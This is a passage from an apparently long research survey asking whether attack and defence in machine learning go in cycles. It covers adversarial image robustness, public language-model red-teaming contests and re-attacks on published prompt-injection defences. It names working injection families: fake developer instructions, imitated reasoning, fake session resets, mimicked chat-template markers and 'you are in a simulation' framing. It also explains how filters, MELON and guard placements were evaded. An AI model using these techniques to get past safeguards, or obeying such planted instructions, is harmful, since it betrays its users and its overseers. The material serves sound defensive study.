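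The corrections changed the ranking. One model's paper reported 68.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, well above the 47.0% that Madry and colleagues reported for adversarial training. AutoAttack lowered these figures to 36.5% and 44.0% respectively, which put adversarial training ahead.

The suite became the basis of a public leaderboard, *RobustBench* (2020). By 2022 it listed more than 120 models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

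### Did broken defences come back?

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a "persistent cycle" in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attacks break them. This is a cycle in the everyday sense, but a metagame cycle would also require broken defences to start working again.

Some later defences reused ideas from defences that had been broken. ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, much like earlier defences that had failed. Its designers tested it more thoroughly than most, but it failed too. Three of the 13 defences in the 2020 study combined several classifiers, although earlier combinations had mostly failed. Another used a noise test that a different group had broken when it was used alone, and added a second check to protect the test. None of these ideas worked better the second time. They appeared to work because their designers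 tested them against attacks that were too weak.

The contest contains a closer match. Kurakin and colleagues note that filters and other ways of cleaning up images had already failed against attackers who knew about them. Such defences still took first and fourth place because the rules kept attackers from seeing them. An old strategy had become useful again, but this was due to the organisers' rules, much as a patch can revive a champion in League of Legends.

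There is also no sign that attackers gave up old methods, which a cycle requires them to do. Averaging over a defence's randomness worked in 2018 and again on ME-Net. A careful tester also counts a defence as beaten if any published attack succeeds.

### Why adversarial training lasted

Adversarial training looks for the classifier settings θ that minimise

average of [ max over δ of loss(*x* + δ, *y*; θ) ]

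where *x* is a training image, *y* is its correct label, and δ is any change within the limit. The inner step searches for the most damaging change to each image, and the outer step adjusts the classifier to withstand it. The search starts afresh as the classifier changes, so training includes an attacker that keeps adapting. TSAIL's denoiser, by contrast, learned from 14 kinds of attack chosen in advance.

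Adversarial training also leaves the gradient usable, so testers can run strong attacks directly. That probably explains why AutoAttack lowered the accuracy under attack claimed by Madry and colleagues by only three percentage points. Adding another defence to adversarial training could reduce that accuracy. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training kept 30% accuracy under attack, less than adversarial training alone, and adding k-Winners-Take-All left almost none. If the added defence blocks the attack used in training, the classifier is never trained on strong adversarial examples.

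KataGo's developers also retrained on attacks, but new variants kept beating the program. One likely reason for the difference is that attacks on images are much more tightly bounded. The attacker may change each colour value by up to a small fixed amount, and the developer can use gradients to search nearly all of the allowed changes efficiently during training. No comparable method exists for searching every way to play a game of Go.

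The protection covers little beyond those bounds. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* says that adversarial training takes a lot of compute for large models, doesn't carry over to other kinds of change, and lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Madry and colleagues' model classified 87% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 95% for a standard classifier in the 2018 study. If attackers could choose freely between kinds of change, developers might face the trade-off that a cycle needs.

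### Can a standard test become something to beat?

Once everyone reports the same score, developers have a reason to build for it. Tramèr and colleagues argue that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it but is still weak. They expected that no automated tool could test every defence properly. AutoAttack had been run on four of the 13 defences they attacked, and it only partly broke two that they broke completely. For example, it left k-Winners-Take-All with 18.5% accuracy, while their own attack reduced it to 0.2%. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to defences that detect and reject suspicious images.

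A later defence, "Ensemble everything everywhere", scored well under AutoAttack, the standard test suite. The changes needed to fool it also looked meaningful to people, which researchers had taken as a sign of real robustness. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that misleading gradients had weakened the attacks and that the defence's real robustness was much lower. The paper compares it to ME-Net, which had failed four years earlier. There is no evidence that its designers set out to beat AutoAttack, and a defence can pass by accident if it disrupts all four of the suite's attacks.

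Defences that adjust themselves while processing an image are also hard to evaluate with standard tests. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, tailored their tests to a range of these defences and found that none was significantly better than a fixed classifier and that some weakened the classifier they were meant to protect.

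RobustBench deals with part of the problem by showing two figures for each model: its accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known accuracy figure, which can reflect stronger attacks. This works only if someone tries stronger attacks on the model. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test, so only a defence that passes it is worth examining further.

AI agents could make that extra work easier. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language-model agents could break published defences. The agent that did best on simplified exercises broke 75% of them but only 13% of real defences, while a stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. These results date from March 2025 and are a poor guide to what newer models can do.

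### The field in 2025 and 2026

Defenders have made real but slow progress against the standard test, which covers only one kind of attack. In 2020, Croce and Hein measured 27.6% robust accuracy for a model on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, with a limit of 4. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists a 2023 model with 53.6% under the same suite and limit, which means it still fails on almost half the images. Both studies used 1,000 images, though not necessarily the same ones.

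More computing power alone is unlikely to close the gap between classifiers and people. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimated that matching human performance on CIFAR-10 with the methods of the time would take about 10³⁰ operations, which would keep 25,000 high-end processors busy for some 3,000 years. People got only about 90% right, because roughly a tenth of the altered images no longer fitted their original labels.

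*Position* (2025) argues that language models present a harder problem. An altered photograph has a correct label and a fixed limit on the changes, while a request to a chatbot usually has neither. Researchers must therefore agree on what counts as a successful attack before they can measure whether defences are improving.

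## Public contests to attack language models, 2023 to 2026

Contest organisers must define a successful attack before anyone enters, because they pay prizes for it. An attacker might win by making a model reveal a secret or making an email assistant send a message its user never asked for. These contests have left a large record of how people attack language models. That record can show attackers and defenders adapting to each other only if each side had a chance to respond to the other's moves.

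### Who moves, and when

The 2023 HackAPrompt contest had only attackers, who tried to override a model's original task in ten fixed challenges (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023, *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*). A contest at SaTML 2024, a machine-learning security conference, added defenders. Teams first built defences to stop a model from revealing a secret, then attacked one another's. The organisers accepted 44 of the 72 submitted defences after checking that the model remained useful, and 35 teams broke at least one (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024, *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*).

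The security company Gray Swan has run the largest contests, on a website called the Arena. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a month-long contest in spring 2025 in which entrants tried to make AI agents break their own rules. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers a contest from late 2025 in which entrants had to use prompt injection and keep any sign of the attack out of the agent's final reply.

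In two other contests, defenders could respond. In Microsoft's LLMail-Inject, the organisers strengthened the defences once, between two phases. Amazon's Nova AI Challenge let both attackers and defenders improve between tournaments.

| Contest | Entrants | Attempts | Targets | Changes between rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt, 2023 | over 2,800 people | over 600,000 | 10 challenges | none |
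| SaTML, 2024 | 163 teams | 137,063 | 44 defences | none once attacks began |
| LLMail-Inject, 2024–25 | 839 people | 461,640 | 2 models, 5 defences | stronger defences, once |
| Amazon Nova, 2025 | 10 teams | 5,000 per tournament | 5 defenders | both sides |
| Gray Swan, spring 2025 | almost 2,000 people | 1.8 million | 22 models | new scenarios |
| Gray Swan, late 2025 | 464 people | 271,588 | 13 models | new scenarios, one new model |

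Comparing success rates between these contests is risky. Zou and colleagues count about 62,000 successes and give an overall success rate of 12.7% of user sessions, or 3.4% of attempts. Dziemian and colleagues count 8,648 successes, or 3.2% of attempts. The two rates per attempt are almost the same, but even they come from different tasks. Setting 12.7% against 3.2% would make models seem to have become four times as robust within a year, because the first figure is a share of sessions and the second a share of attempts.

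### Amazon's tournaments

Amazon's contest came closest to repeated rounds of attack and defence. Five university teams built automated attackers, and five built defenders around the same small coding model. In each of three tournaments, every attacker held 200 conversations with every defender. The attacker won a conversation if the defender wrote insecure code or helped with a cyberattack. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) gives the results of all 75 match-ups.

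The scoring penalised defenders for refusing everything. Organisers multiplied each defender's success rate by the fourth power of its usefulness relative to the original model. In the first tournament, one defender stopped 87% of attacks but kept 75% of its usefulness, and scored 27. Another stopped 50%, stayed fully useful and scored 50.

The table below gives the totals across match-ups. Its last column covers conversations recorded only as defender failures, which counted as wins for the attacker.

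| Tournament | Attack success rate (% of conversations) | Insecure code | Help with cyberattacks | Defender failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.2 | 967 | 587 | 6 |
| 2 | 32.7 | 1,378 | 237 | 22 |
| 3 | 26.8 | 1,039 | 178 | 121 |

Sahai and colleagues write that the defenders became safer with each tournament. The overall rate doesn't show this, but that doesn't refute the claim, because the attackers were also improving and, from the second tournament onwards, could first probe each defender in 200 unscored conversations. The organisers found that simple attacks from the first tournament often failed in the second, which suggests that protections were accumulating.

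The types of successful attack changed more than the success rate. Attackers got far less help with cyberattacks, and both sides turned their attention to insecure code. A defender can refuse to help with a cyberattack, but has to answer an innocent-looking programming request with secure code. Part of the shift is due to the grading, because annotators looked for help with cyberattacks only in conversations without insecure code. The grading can't explain most of the shift, because insecure code was only slightly more common in the third tournament than in the first. Attackers had moved from a well-defended target to a weaker one, as in the A/B example. Three tournaments were too few to show whether they would move back.

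Averages across attackers also understate how successful the strongest one is. The leading attacker's success rate across all five defenders was 44% in the first tournament, 38% in the second and 59% in the third. In the third tournament, the second-placed defender lost at most 18% of its conversations to each of four attackers, but 66% to the leading one. It would have looked like one of the weakest defenders if it had faced only that attacker.

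None of the three payoff tables contains a ring if an attacker needs more than 50% to beat a defender. Every defender that a weaker attacker beat also lost to the stronger ones. Sahai and colleagues still saw the teams' rankings change a lot from one tournament to the next. They attribute this to the defenders' training data, since defenders were more likely to train on attacks from more successful attackers. Defenders that had done badly also had more successful attacks to learn from.

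Success attracting a counter in this way is half of the mechanism that drives a cycle. The other half would be defenders losing their protection against older attacks, but readers can't check for that in the published tables. The organisers reshuffled the team labels each time, so teams can't be tracked between tables, and the tables include no results for old attackers against new defenders.

### LLMail-Inject: the defenders reply once

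Entrants in Microsoft's contest, described in *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), wrote an email to a simulated assistant that was summarising its user's inbox. They won if the email made the assistant send a particular message to a particular address without any detector flagging the attack. The organisers told entrants how the defences worked and, after each attempt, which steps had succeeded.

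The first phase, from December 2024 to February 2025, drew 370,724 attempts, of which about 3,000 succeeded completely. Attackers faced a trade-off, because emails that got the assistant to act were also easier to detect. The assistant used its email tool in response to 19% of the emails that detectors caught, compared with 4% of those they missed.

Before the second phase (March and April 2025), the organisers updated the detectors and added warnings to the assistant's instructions. They also had a language model rewrite the instructions for the judge, a second model that screens emails, using the attacks that had fooled it. In the first phase's fourth scenario, where attackers also had to extract a figure from another email, 17% of the teams that tried had beaten GPT-4o-mini with all its defences running. The second phase dropped that scenario, and no one beat that combination in either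 remaining scenario. Abdelnabi and colleagues changed so much at once that they can't tell which measure helped.

They later ran the detectors on attacks from both phases, which gives part of a cross-round table. The partial table includes every attack that got the assistant to use its email tool, even if a detector caught it at the time. TaskTracker looks for changes in a model's internal activity after it reads the emails.

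| Detector | Caught from phase 1 (%) | Caught from phase 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier, original | 60.4 | 42.5 |
| Text classifier, updated | 67.8 | 48.7 |
| TaskTracker with Phi-3 | 76.1 | 89.6 |
| TaskTracker with Phi-4 (newer) | 88.1 | 99.8 |
| Judge | 99.4 | 96.5 |

The text classifier's results look like an arms race. The update improved detection of both old and new attacks, but the new attacks evaded both versions more often than the old ones did. In contrast, even the older version of TaskTracker caught later attacks more often than earlier ones. In a full cross-round table, that would be one sign of a cycle. Here it could have other causes, since the second phase used only two of the original four scenarios.

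The organisers blocked sentences that had succeeded in the first phase, along with close paraphrases. This made a cycle almost impossible, because entrants couldn't bring back an old attack even if it would have worked. Card-game publishers do much the same when they retire cards.

### The same families kept working

A blocklist stops particular wordings more easily than the technique behind them. Winning teams in both phases of LLMail-Inject imitated the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply, so that the assistant would treat part of an email as a new request. This continued in the second phase even though the organisers had started removing such markers from emails.

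Zou and colleagues describe three common families of attack in spring 2025: fake developer instructions, text that imitates the model's own reasoning, and false claims that a new session has begun. The first two were still common late that year. Dziemian and colleagues identified 27 families, of which fake reasoning succeeded most often, in 4.3% of attempts. Fake developer instructions succeeded in 3.6%.

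The order of the families means little, though, because all but three had success rates between 3.0% and 4.3%, and a typical attempt combined about four families. Fake reasoning may also have ranked first because the organisers switched off the reasoning mode of most models.

The leading attack families stayed in use throughout 2025 rather than fading and returning, which counts against a cycle. But a label as broad as "fake reasoning" could hide a series of new variants, as "circle attack" did in Go.

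Writing in other languages may be an attack family that declined. One of the winning teams in LLMail-Inject's first phase found it highly effective against GPT-4o-mini. In the late-2025 contest, entrants used it in only 1,550 attempts, of which 1.9% succeeded. The tasks and models were different, so the method may never have suited the later contest.

### Transfer between models

Dziemian and colleagues collected 2,679 successful attacks and tried each one on the contest's other models. Attacks transferred much more often from robust models to weaker ones than the other way. The 44 attacks that entrants had found on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded on the other models at rates from 44% to 81%. Attacks found on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 1% of the time. Zou and colleagues had seen the same tendency in the spring,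 and found that models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses.

This pattern is largely transitive, with strong attacks beating nearly every model and weak attacks beating only weak models. Some individual attacks may form rings, but they don't dominate the averages. The averages make transfer look easier than it is, because entrants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another. Another problem is that four people wrote all the attacks in four of the five groups of near-identical attacks that worked across several models and scenarios. The largest group, which told the model it was inside a simulation, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

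The most robust models ranked more consistently than the least robust ones. Claude models were the most robust in both Gray Swan contests, although the versions differed. In late 2025, Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate per attempt, at 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 8.5%. Entrants broke Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. But when every model faced the same collected attacks, the attacks succeeded less often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (45%) than against Qwen3 VL (53%) or Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%).

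Attack success also depended on the type of task. Dziemian and colleagues write that every model except Opus 4.5 was most vulnerable when using tools such as email or shopping services. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also an exception in their figures, since attacks succeeded 16.2% of the time when it operated a computer screen and 8.9% when it used tools. General ability did not reliably predict robustness. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a test of graduate-level science, but attackers succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini.

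Old attacks work less often on newer models. Gemini 3 Pro, which wasn't in the contest, was vulnerable to 16% of the collected attacks, compared with 45% for its predecessor. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed emails from their contest and found success rates of 58% on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini and 23% on GPT-5. Both tests reused fixed attacks, so attackers who could adapt to the newer models would probably do better.

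### How the rules shape the record

Prizes affect which attacks entrants send. LLMail-Inject paid more for early solutions and cut the value of a scenario by 15% for each team that solved it. After ten teams had solved a scenario, it was worth a fifth of its original value, which pushed entrants towards unsolved ones. The spring 2025 contest had a prize pool of $171,800, with awards for first breaks, speed and total breaks, among others. Someone chasing the total has good reason to reuse one working method on as many models and scenarios as possible, so a few persistent people can make an attack family look dominant.

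Gray Swan's *agent red teaming* page also lists $100 each for the first 50 newcomers to break a model, and $10,000 for examples of models refusing harmless requests. The prize for needless refusals is useful because a model that refuses everything would score best if models were judged only on how often attacks succeed.

According to Gray Swan, the Arena's general rules barred entrants from using automated attack tools and from sharing jailbreaks before the prizes had been awarded. The replicator equation assumes that players can copy whatever is working, so entrants under such rules should adapt more slowly than attackers on the open internet. Entrants could still reuse their own successful attacks, and in late 2025 the 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity.

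What organisers publish affects the next contest. Microsoft released all its attacks for anyone to study or reuse. After the late 2025 contest, Gray Swan gave each developer the attacks on its own models but published only 95, all of which had worked on Qwen and failed on every closed model. Holding back attacks limits misuse, but it also means that defenders know more about the previous round than most attackers do. Developers can train against the strongest attacks before the next contest, while newcomers can't learn from them.

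Teams may also hold back their best attacks. In Amazon's contest, defenders trained on the attacks used in the previous tournament, so attackers had an incentive to save their best methods for the final. An attack that appears new in a final may therefore have been ready months earlier. Sahai and colleagues recommend more frequent tournaments, or a continuous one, with rankings based on several results.

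Timing can distort comparisons between models too. Zou and colleagues warn that the success rate of attacks on OpenAI's o3 may be inflated because the model was added late, when entrants had more experience. The models in the Gray Swan contests did not learn from attacks during a contest, and no defender patched them, so a working attack could keep succeeding until the contest closed. In late 2025, successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, apart from some jumps when entrants seem to have found a method they could reuse.

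### Repeated contests and the October 2026 relaunch

Gray Swan has since run further editions of its prompt-injection contest in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. On 20 October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with its largest contest yet, Indirect Prompt Injection Black. It offered $300,000 in prizes, with money from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection, and added new scenarios each week until 2 November, as Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*.

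Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that in the first Arena contest, in September 2024, clever attackers could usually jailbreak even the best-defended models within about a day. He says models have become much more robust since. Attacking an agent also takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, and fewer people are both able and willing to do it, so a falling success rate could partly reflect a shortage of skilled attackers. Automated attackers may make up for that shortage. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that OpenAI's system of the same name found more working attacks than human entrants did on scenarios from the late 2025 contest.

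Six or seven editions in about a year could provide the repeated rounds that earlier contests lacked. But Dziemian and colleagues planned new scenarios and the latest models for each edition, which keeps the contest relevant but makes the editions harder to compare. The conditions have also changed. In late 2025, the organisers asked developers to turn off separate filters, whereas the October 2026 contest tested agents in the software that companies use in production.

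The contests up to late 2025 can't show whether attackers and defenders go round in circles. In HackAPrompt, the SaTML contest and the two Gray Swan contests, attackers moved last, so the results show what worked against a fixed set of defences. LLMail-Inject let defenders respond once but banned the old attacks. Amazon let both sides adapt, but only for a few months, and didn't test old attackers against new defenders. To find a cycle, organisers would have to publish results for attackers from each round against defenders from every round, across several editions.

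## Published language-model defences attacked again

Contest entrants attack the models that organisers choose. Researchers have also attacked published language-model defences again, as they did with image classifiers, and most of these defences failed too.

### Twelve defences in October 2025

Nasr and colleagues chose twelve defences of four kinds for *The Attacker Moves Second*. Three change the prompt, for instance by repeating the user's request after any outside text. Three retrain the model on examples of attacks. Four are filters, separate models that flag suspicious text. The other two, MELON and Data Sentinel, depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. MELON, for example, runs the agent a second time with a harmless dummy task in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same actions again, the instruction to take them probably came from the text it was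 reading.

The researchers used four kinds of attack. Gradient attacks use the model's internals to work out which changes to the text help the attack succeed. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model on its own successes and failures. In search attacks, a language model keeps rewriting the most promising attempts. Human attacks came from a contest with more than 500 entrants and $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, the researchers picked the attacks they thought most likely to work, so the study shows whether a defence can be beaten but doesn't test every attack against every defence.

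Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences, although the designers of most had reported rates near zero. The table gives results for an agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attack success rate is the share of test scenarios in which an attack succeeded, and the search could make up to 800 attempts in each scenario. The last column shows the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

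| Defence | Static attack (%) | Adaptive search (%) | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 74 |
| Spotlighting (prompt) | 28 | 99 | 75 |
| Prompt sandwiching (prompt) | 21 | 95 | 73 |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26 | 94 | 72 |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28 | 90 | 59 |
| MELON (secret) | 0 | 89 | 58 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0 | 71 | 39 |

PIGuard held up best, but it also stopped the agent from doing almost half of the work it could otherwise do.

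The retrained models did no better. Static attack had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist prompt injection, but the search reached 96%. In the researchers' own runs, the training cut the static attack's success rate from 35% to 5% and raised the median number of queries the search needed to find a working attack from 14 to 37, which an automated attacker can still make very easily. Reinforcement learning beat Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, on every request. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) says that Schwinn and Geisler had also reached 100% against Circuit Breakers, by making three changes to an attack that the defence's designers had used.

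Information about how MELON worked raised the search's success rate against it on Llama 3.3 from 76% to 95% of scenarios.

The results for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini show how a static test can overstate how well a defence works. The static attack never worked on this model, even without a defence, so any defence tested with that attack would have got a perfect score. The search succeeded in 75% of scenarios against the undefended model and in 47% to 81% with a defence added. Nasr and colleagues expect that the search would break the model in most scenarios if it had a larger budget.

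People beat every challenge in the contest. On 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and at least one person succeeded in each. That comparison favours people, because hundreds of them could try a scenario while the search ran only once. The best individual succeeded in 75%. Success rates per attempt are harder to interpret. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, entrants succeeded in 29% of attempts without Spotlighting and 44% with it. Spotlighting probably didn't make attacks easier, and the difference may come from who attempted each version.

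*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites an earlier language-model study with a similar result, in which Zhan and colleagues got past all eight prompt-injection defences they tested, each more than half the time.

### Why training on fixed attacks didn't carry over

A model trained on a fixed set of attacks learns to recognise those attacks, but an attacker can phrase the same demand in many other ways. Most of the attempts by Nasr and colleagues' attacker against the retrained models were disguised as messages from the system. Training on fixed attacks had also failed for image classifiers, but adversarial training, which searches for new attacks, still gave some protection.

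*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to two causes. The first is that existing defences check whether text looks like an attack, when they should check whether the agent's next action serves the user's task. A filter that has learned to spot commands can miss a demand that isn't phrased as one. The second is that the training examples come from a handful of templates. Generating more examples automatically may not help, because an attacker rewarded only for success tends to repeat whatever worked first.

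He and colleagues built a defence to address both causes. They trained a model to check each action against the user's request, using attacks from an automated attacker that earned extra reward for variety. Six adaptive attacks on this defence succeeded in 2.9% of scenarios on one model (7 of 240) and 3.75% on another (9 of 240). However, these results come from the defence's own designers, and the near-zero figures for the twelve earlier defences also came from their designers.

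### Static and adaptive results in 2026

The same study, from June 2026, tested seven existing defences on two small open models. For each defence, He and colleagues compared the most successful static attack with the most successful adaptive one. On Qwen3-4B, the static attacks succeeded in 21.7% of scenarios on average and the adaptive attacks in 41.8%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average for adaptive attacks was 11.5 percentage points higher. Part of the difference may come from the choice of scenarios, because the static attacks ran on 420 scenarios and the adaptive attacks on 40 that the researchers had chosen as vulnerable.

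All these defences stay the same while the attacker learns. In September 2026, Le and colleagues tested a defence that also learns. Whenever an attack succeeds, a language model writes a rule about what to check for and how to respond, and the agent receives the most relevant rules with each new request. AutoDAN-Turbo, an adaptive jailbreak, succeeded on 98% of harmful requests to DeepSeek-V4-Flash with no defence, 80% to 98% with one of four existing defences, and 18% with the learning defence. In a run of 100 requests, the median successful jailbreak took 11.5 iterations with the learning defence, up from 3 with no defence.

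Much of this protection came early. In another test, on the model GLM-5.2, the X-Teaming attack succeeded on 23.4% of requests with no defence, 13.4% with a set of rules frozen after the first 100 requests, and 9.4% when the rules could keep growing.

A defence that stores its lessons should continue to work against old attacks. However, the agent receives only three rules for each request, plus the more general rules that cover them, so a large collection could crowd out a rule that the agent still needs. Le and colleagues didn't test this, since they started each benchmark with no rules. They warn that the defence may be less effective against attacks unlike earlier ones.

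Some defences outside the model have held up better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets protected by nine different defences, making more than 20,000 attacks over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter written in ordinary code, which checked each reply before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Code can probably find a known secret much more easily than it can judge whether advice is dangerous.

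*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that attacks on another defence that works from outside the model succeeded 4.2% of the time before adaptation and 2.6% after, though the sample is tiny (*n* = 3). Nasr and colleagues left out defences that fix an agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because their attacks would necessarily have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. Such defences suit only a limited range of tasks, but where they apply, they work against whole families of attack at once, so attackers gain nothing by going back to an old one.

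By November 2026, static attacks were of little use against leading models. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) date the decline of these attacks to the middle of 2025 in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, and report that attacks carried over from Gray Swan's contest succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Siren, the only adaptive attacker they could find with public code, rarely worked even on the previous generation of models.

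Kurakin and colleagues then built a stronger attacker from teams of AI agents that share notes as they search. It reliably got models, including models that had looked robust in the contest, to take actions the user hadn't asked for. More capable attacking agents succeeded more often. The actions were random and mostly harmless, so the test measures whether a model obeys planted instructions, not whether it would do something plainly dangerous. The researchers also switched off the separate defences around Gemini. Still, old attacks became less effective while more capable attackers found new ones, which is the pattern of an arms race. The researchers report no old attack that began to work again.

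### Do attack-by-defence tables contain rings?

*PandaGuard* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 attacks and nine defences on 49 models and found no defence that was best in every respect. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, September 2026) came to a similar conclusion after testing 19 attacks and 15 defences. This is a much weaker finding than a rock-paper-scissors cycle. *PandaGuard* includes cost and ordinary performance among its criteria, so a defence could stop the most attacks and still not be best in every respect because it was slow. Its attacks also had a fairly clear order of strength. The best, a random search, succeeded on 24% of requests on average, and the next two on 15% and 13%.

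Even if the best defence depends on the attack, play need not go in circles. In Nasr and colleagues' results for Llama 3.3, the static attack succeeded less often against prompt sandwiching (25%) than against Model Armor (33%), while the search succeeded more often against prompt sandwiching (100%) than against Model Armor (82%). The attacker has no reason to switch, because the search does better against both defences, so a developer choosing between these two would pick Model Armor and stay with it. The search beat the static attack in all 32 combinations of model and defence in that study, by at least 47 percentage points.

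The next table shows some of Luo and Han's results for Vicuna, an older open model. It gives the percentage of 100 harmful requests on which each attack succeeded at least once in its allotted tries, which ranged from 5 to 80. The suffix attack adds a computer-generated string to the request, and the style attack restricts how the model may answer. The disguise attack hides the request in a harmless-looking format, and the rewriting attack has another model reword it. The first four guards screen the request. In the last row, WildGuard, one of those four, screens the request and the model's reply together.

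| Guard | Suffix | Style | Disguise | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 1 | 94 | 100 | 94 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 60 | 0 | 57 | 94 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 18 | 17 | 26 | 62 |
| WildGuard on the request | 3 | 2 | 23 | 60 |
| WildGuard on the reply | 14 | 9 | 65 | 38 |

None of the four guards that screen requests is best against every attack. The perplexity filter, which rejects improbable strings of text, does best against suffixes, Prompt Guard 2 against style restrictions, and WildGuard against the other two attacks. The developer has no reason to choose gpt-oss-safeguard, which does worse than WildGuard against every attack. Attackers facing WildGuard would choose rewriting, which succeeds on 60% of requests, and the developer can't lower that rate by switching to another of these guards. Since neither side gains by switching, this is a saddle point, and play settles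 there. The results for GPT-3.5 also have a saddle point, at 64%, with gpt-oss-safeguard in place of WildGuard.

Adding the last row produces a ring of two attacks and two defences, which also appears on GPT-3.5. Rewriting succeeds 60% of the time when WildGuard screens requests, so the developer moves WildGuard to replies, where rewriting succeeds only 38% of the time. Attackers then switch to disguise, which succeeds 65% of the time. The developer moves WildGuard back to requests, where disguise succeeds 23% of the time, and attackers return to rewriting. The Nash equilibrium for Vicuna mixes both attacks and both positions, with an attack success rate of about 47%, assuming the developer keeps one position throughout an attacker's tries.

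The ring matters only if the developer has to choose a single defence. Luo and Han also tested a combination with three guards on the request, a safety reminder in the prompt and two guards on the reply, with WildGuard in both positions. Against this combination, each of their five main attacks succeeded on at most 4% of requests to Vicuna and 6% of requests to GPT-3.5. The combination lowered the quality of ordinary answers by about 15%, averaged over three other models. Another combination held the attacks to 5% and 7% and lowered quality by 9%, slightly less than WildGuard alone did when screening requests, but it needs a lot of extra computing and adds about two seconds to each reply. Defences can therefore be combined here with fairly modest drawbacks, which removes one of the conditions for a cycle.

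Luo and Han chose main attacks that worked well on undefended models, so none was designed to get past these guards. Given the results for the twelve defences, we can't assume that an adaptive attacker would also have a success rate of 4%.

The study's results for undefended models contain another ring, but attackers could ignore it. One suffix attack succeeded on every request to Llama 3.1 but only 2% of requests to Llama 2, while another succeeded on 30% for Llama 3.1 and 97% for Llama 2. A developer choosing between those models could go back and forth as attackers switched suffixes. Attackers who used the disguise attack would not need to switch, because it succeeded on 100% of requests to Llama 3.1 and 97% to Llama 2, though it had more tries.

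### Software repair as a repeated game

Payoff tables show what attackers and defenders could gain by switching, but not whether they actually switch. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents took turns attacking and repairing software. It ran for 576 rounds in 84 histories across five software environments. Within each history, the changed software carried over from one round to the next. The attacking agent could read the latest repair, and the defending agent could see the attacker's exploits (programs or inputs that take advantage of a flaw).

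The main analysis covers the 117 rounds in which the defender moved first and changed the code. The attacker won 115 of them. Both of the defender's wins came from the same environment, which supplied 49 of the rounds.

This is less one-sided than it looks, because the attacker also wins if the repaired software doesn't build or no longer does its job. Heldt and colleagues reviewed only five rounds in detail. In one of them, a repair stopped the original exploit, but the attacker read the repair and a later attack got through. It is unknown how many of the 115 wins were like this.

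In a separate experiment, seven AI systems tried to repair the same environments in single attempts. Their average scores were zero in two environments and 0.08 out of 1 in a third. Those three environments account for 47 of the 117 rounds, so the defender probably never had a working repair in many of those rounds.

The rounds within a history also depend on one another. If an agent can't fix a flaw, the attacker may use it to win round after round, and each win adds to the total. The 117 rounds therefore provide much less evidence than 117 independent contests would.

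Another set of tests gives a better idea of how often a partial repair leaves the code open to other exploits. Heldt and colleagues looked at 524 stretches of defensive work in which the original exploit no longer succeeded and the code stayed unchanged between tests. In 92 of them (18%), at least one other exploit still worked. Some of these stretches were unfinished work, and the stretches too come from overlapping histories.

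The list of winners doesn't show whether attackers kept finding new flaws or returned to old ones that a later change had reopened. The published results don't include any tests of early exploits against later versions of the code.

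## Attackers and defenders trained against each other

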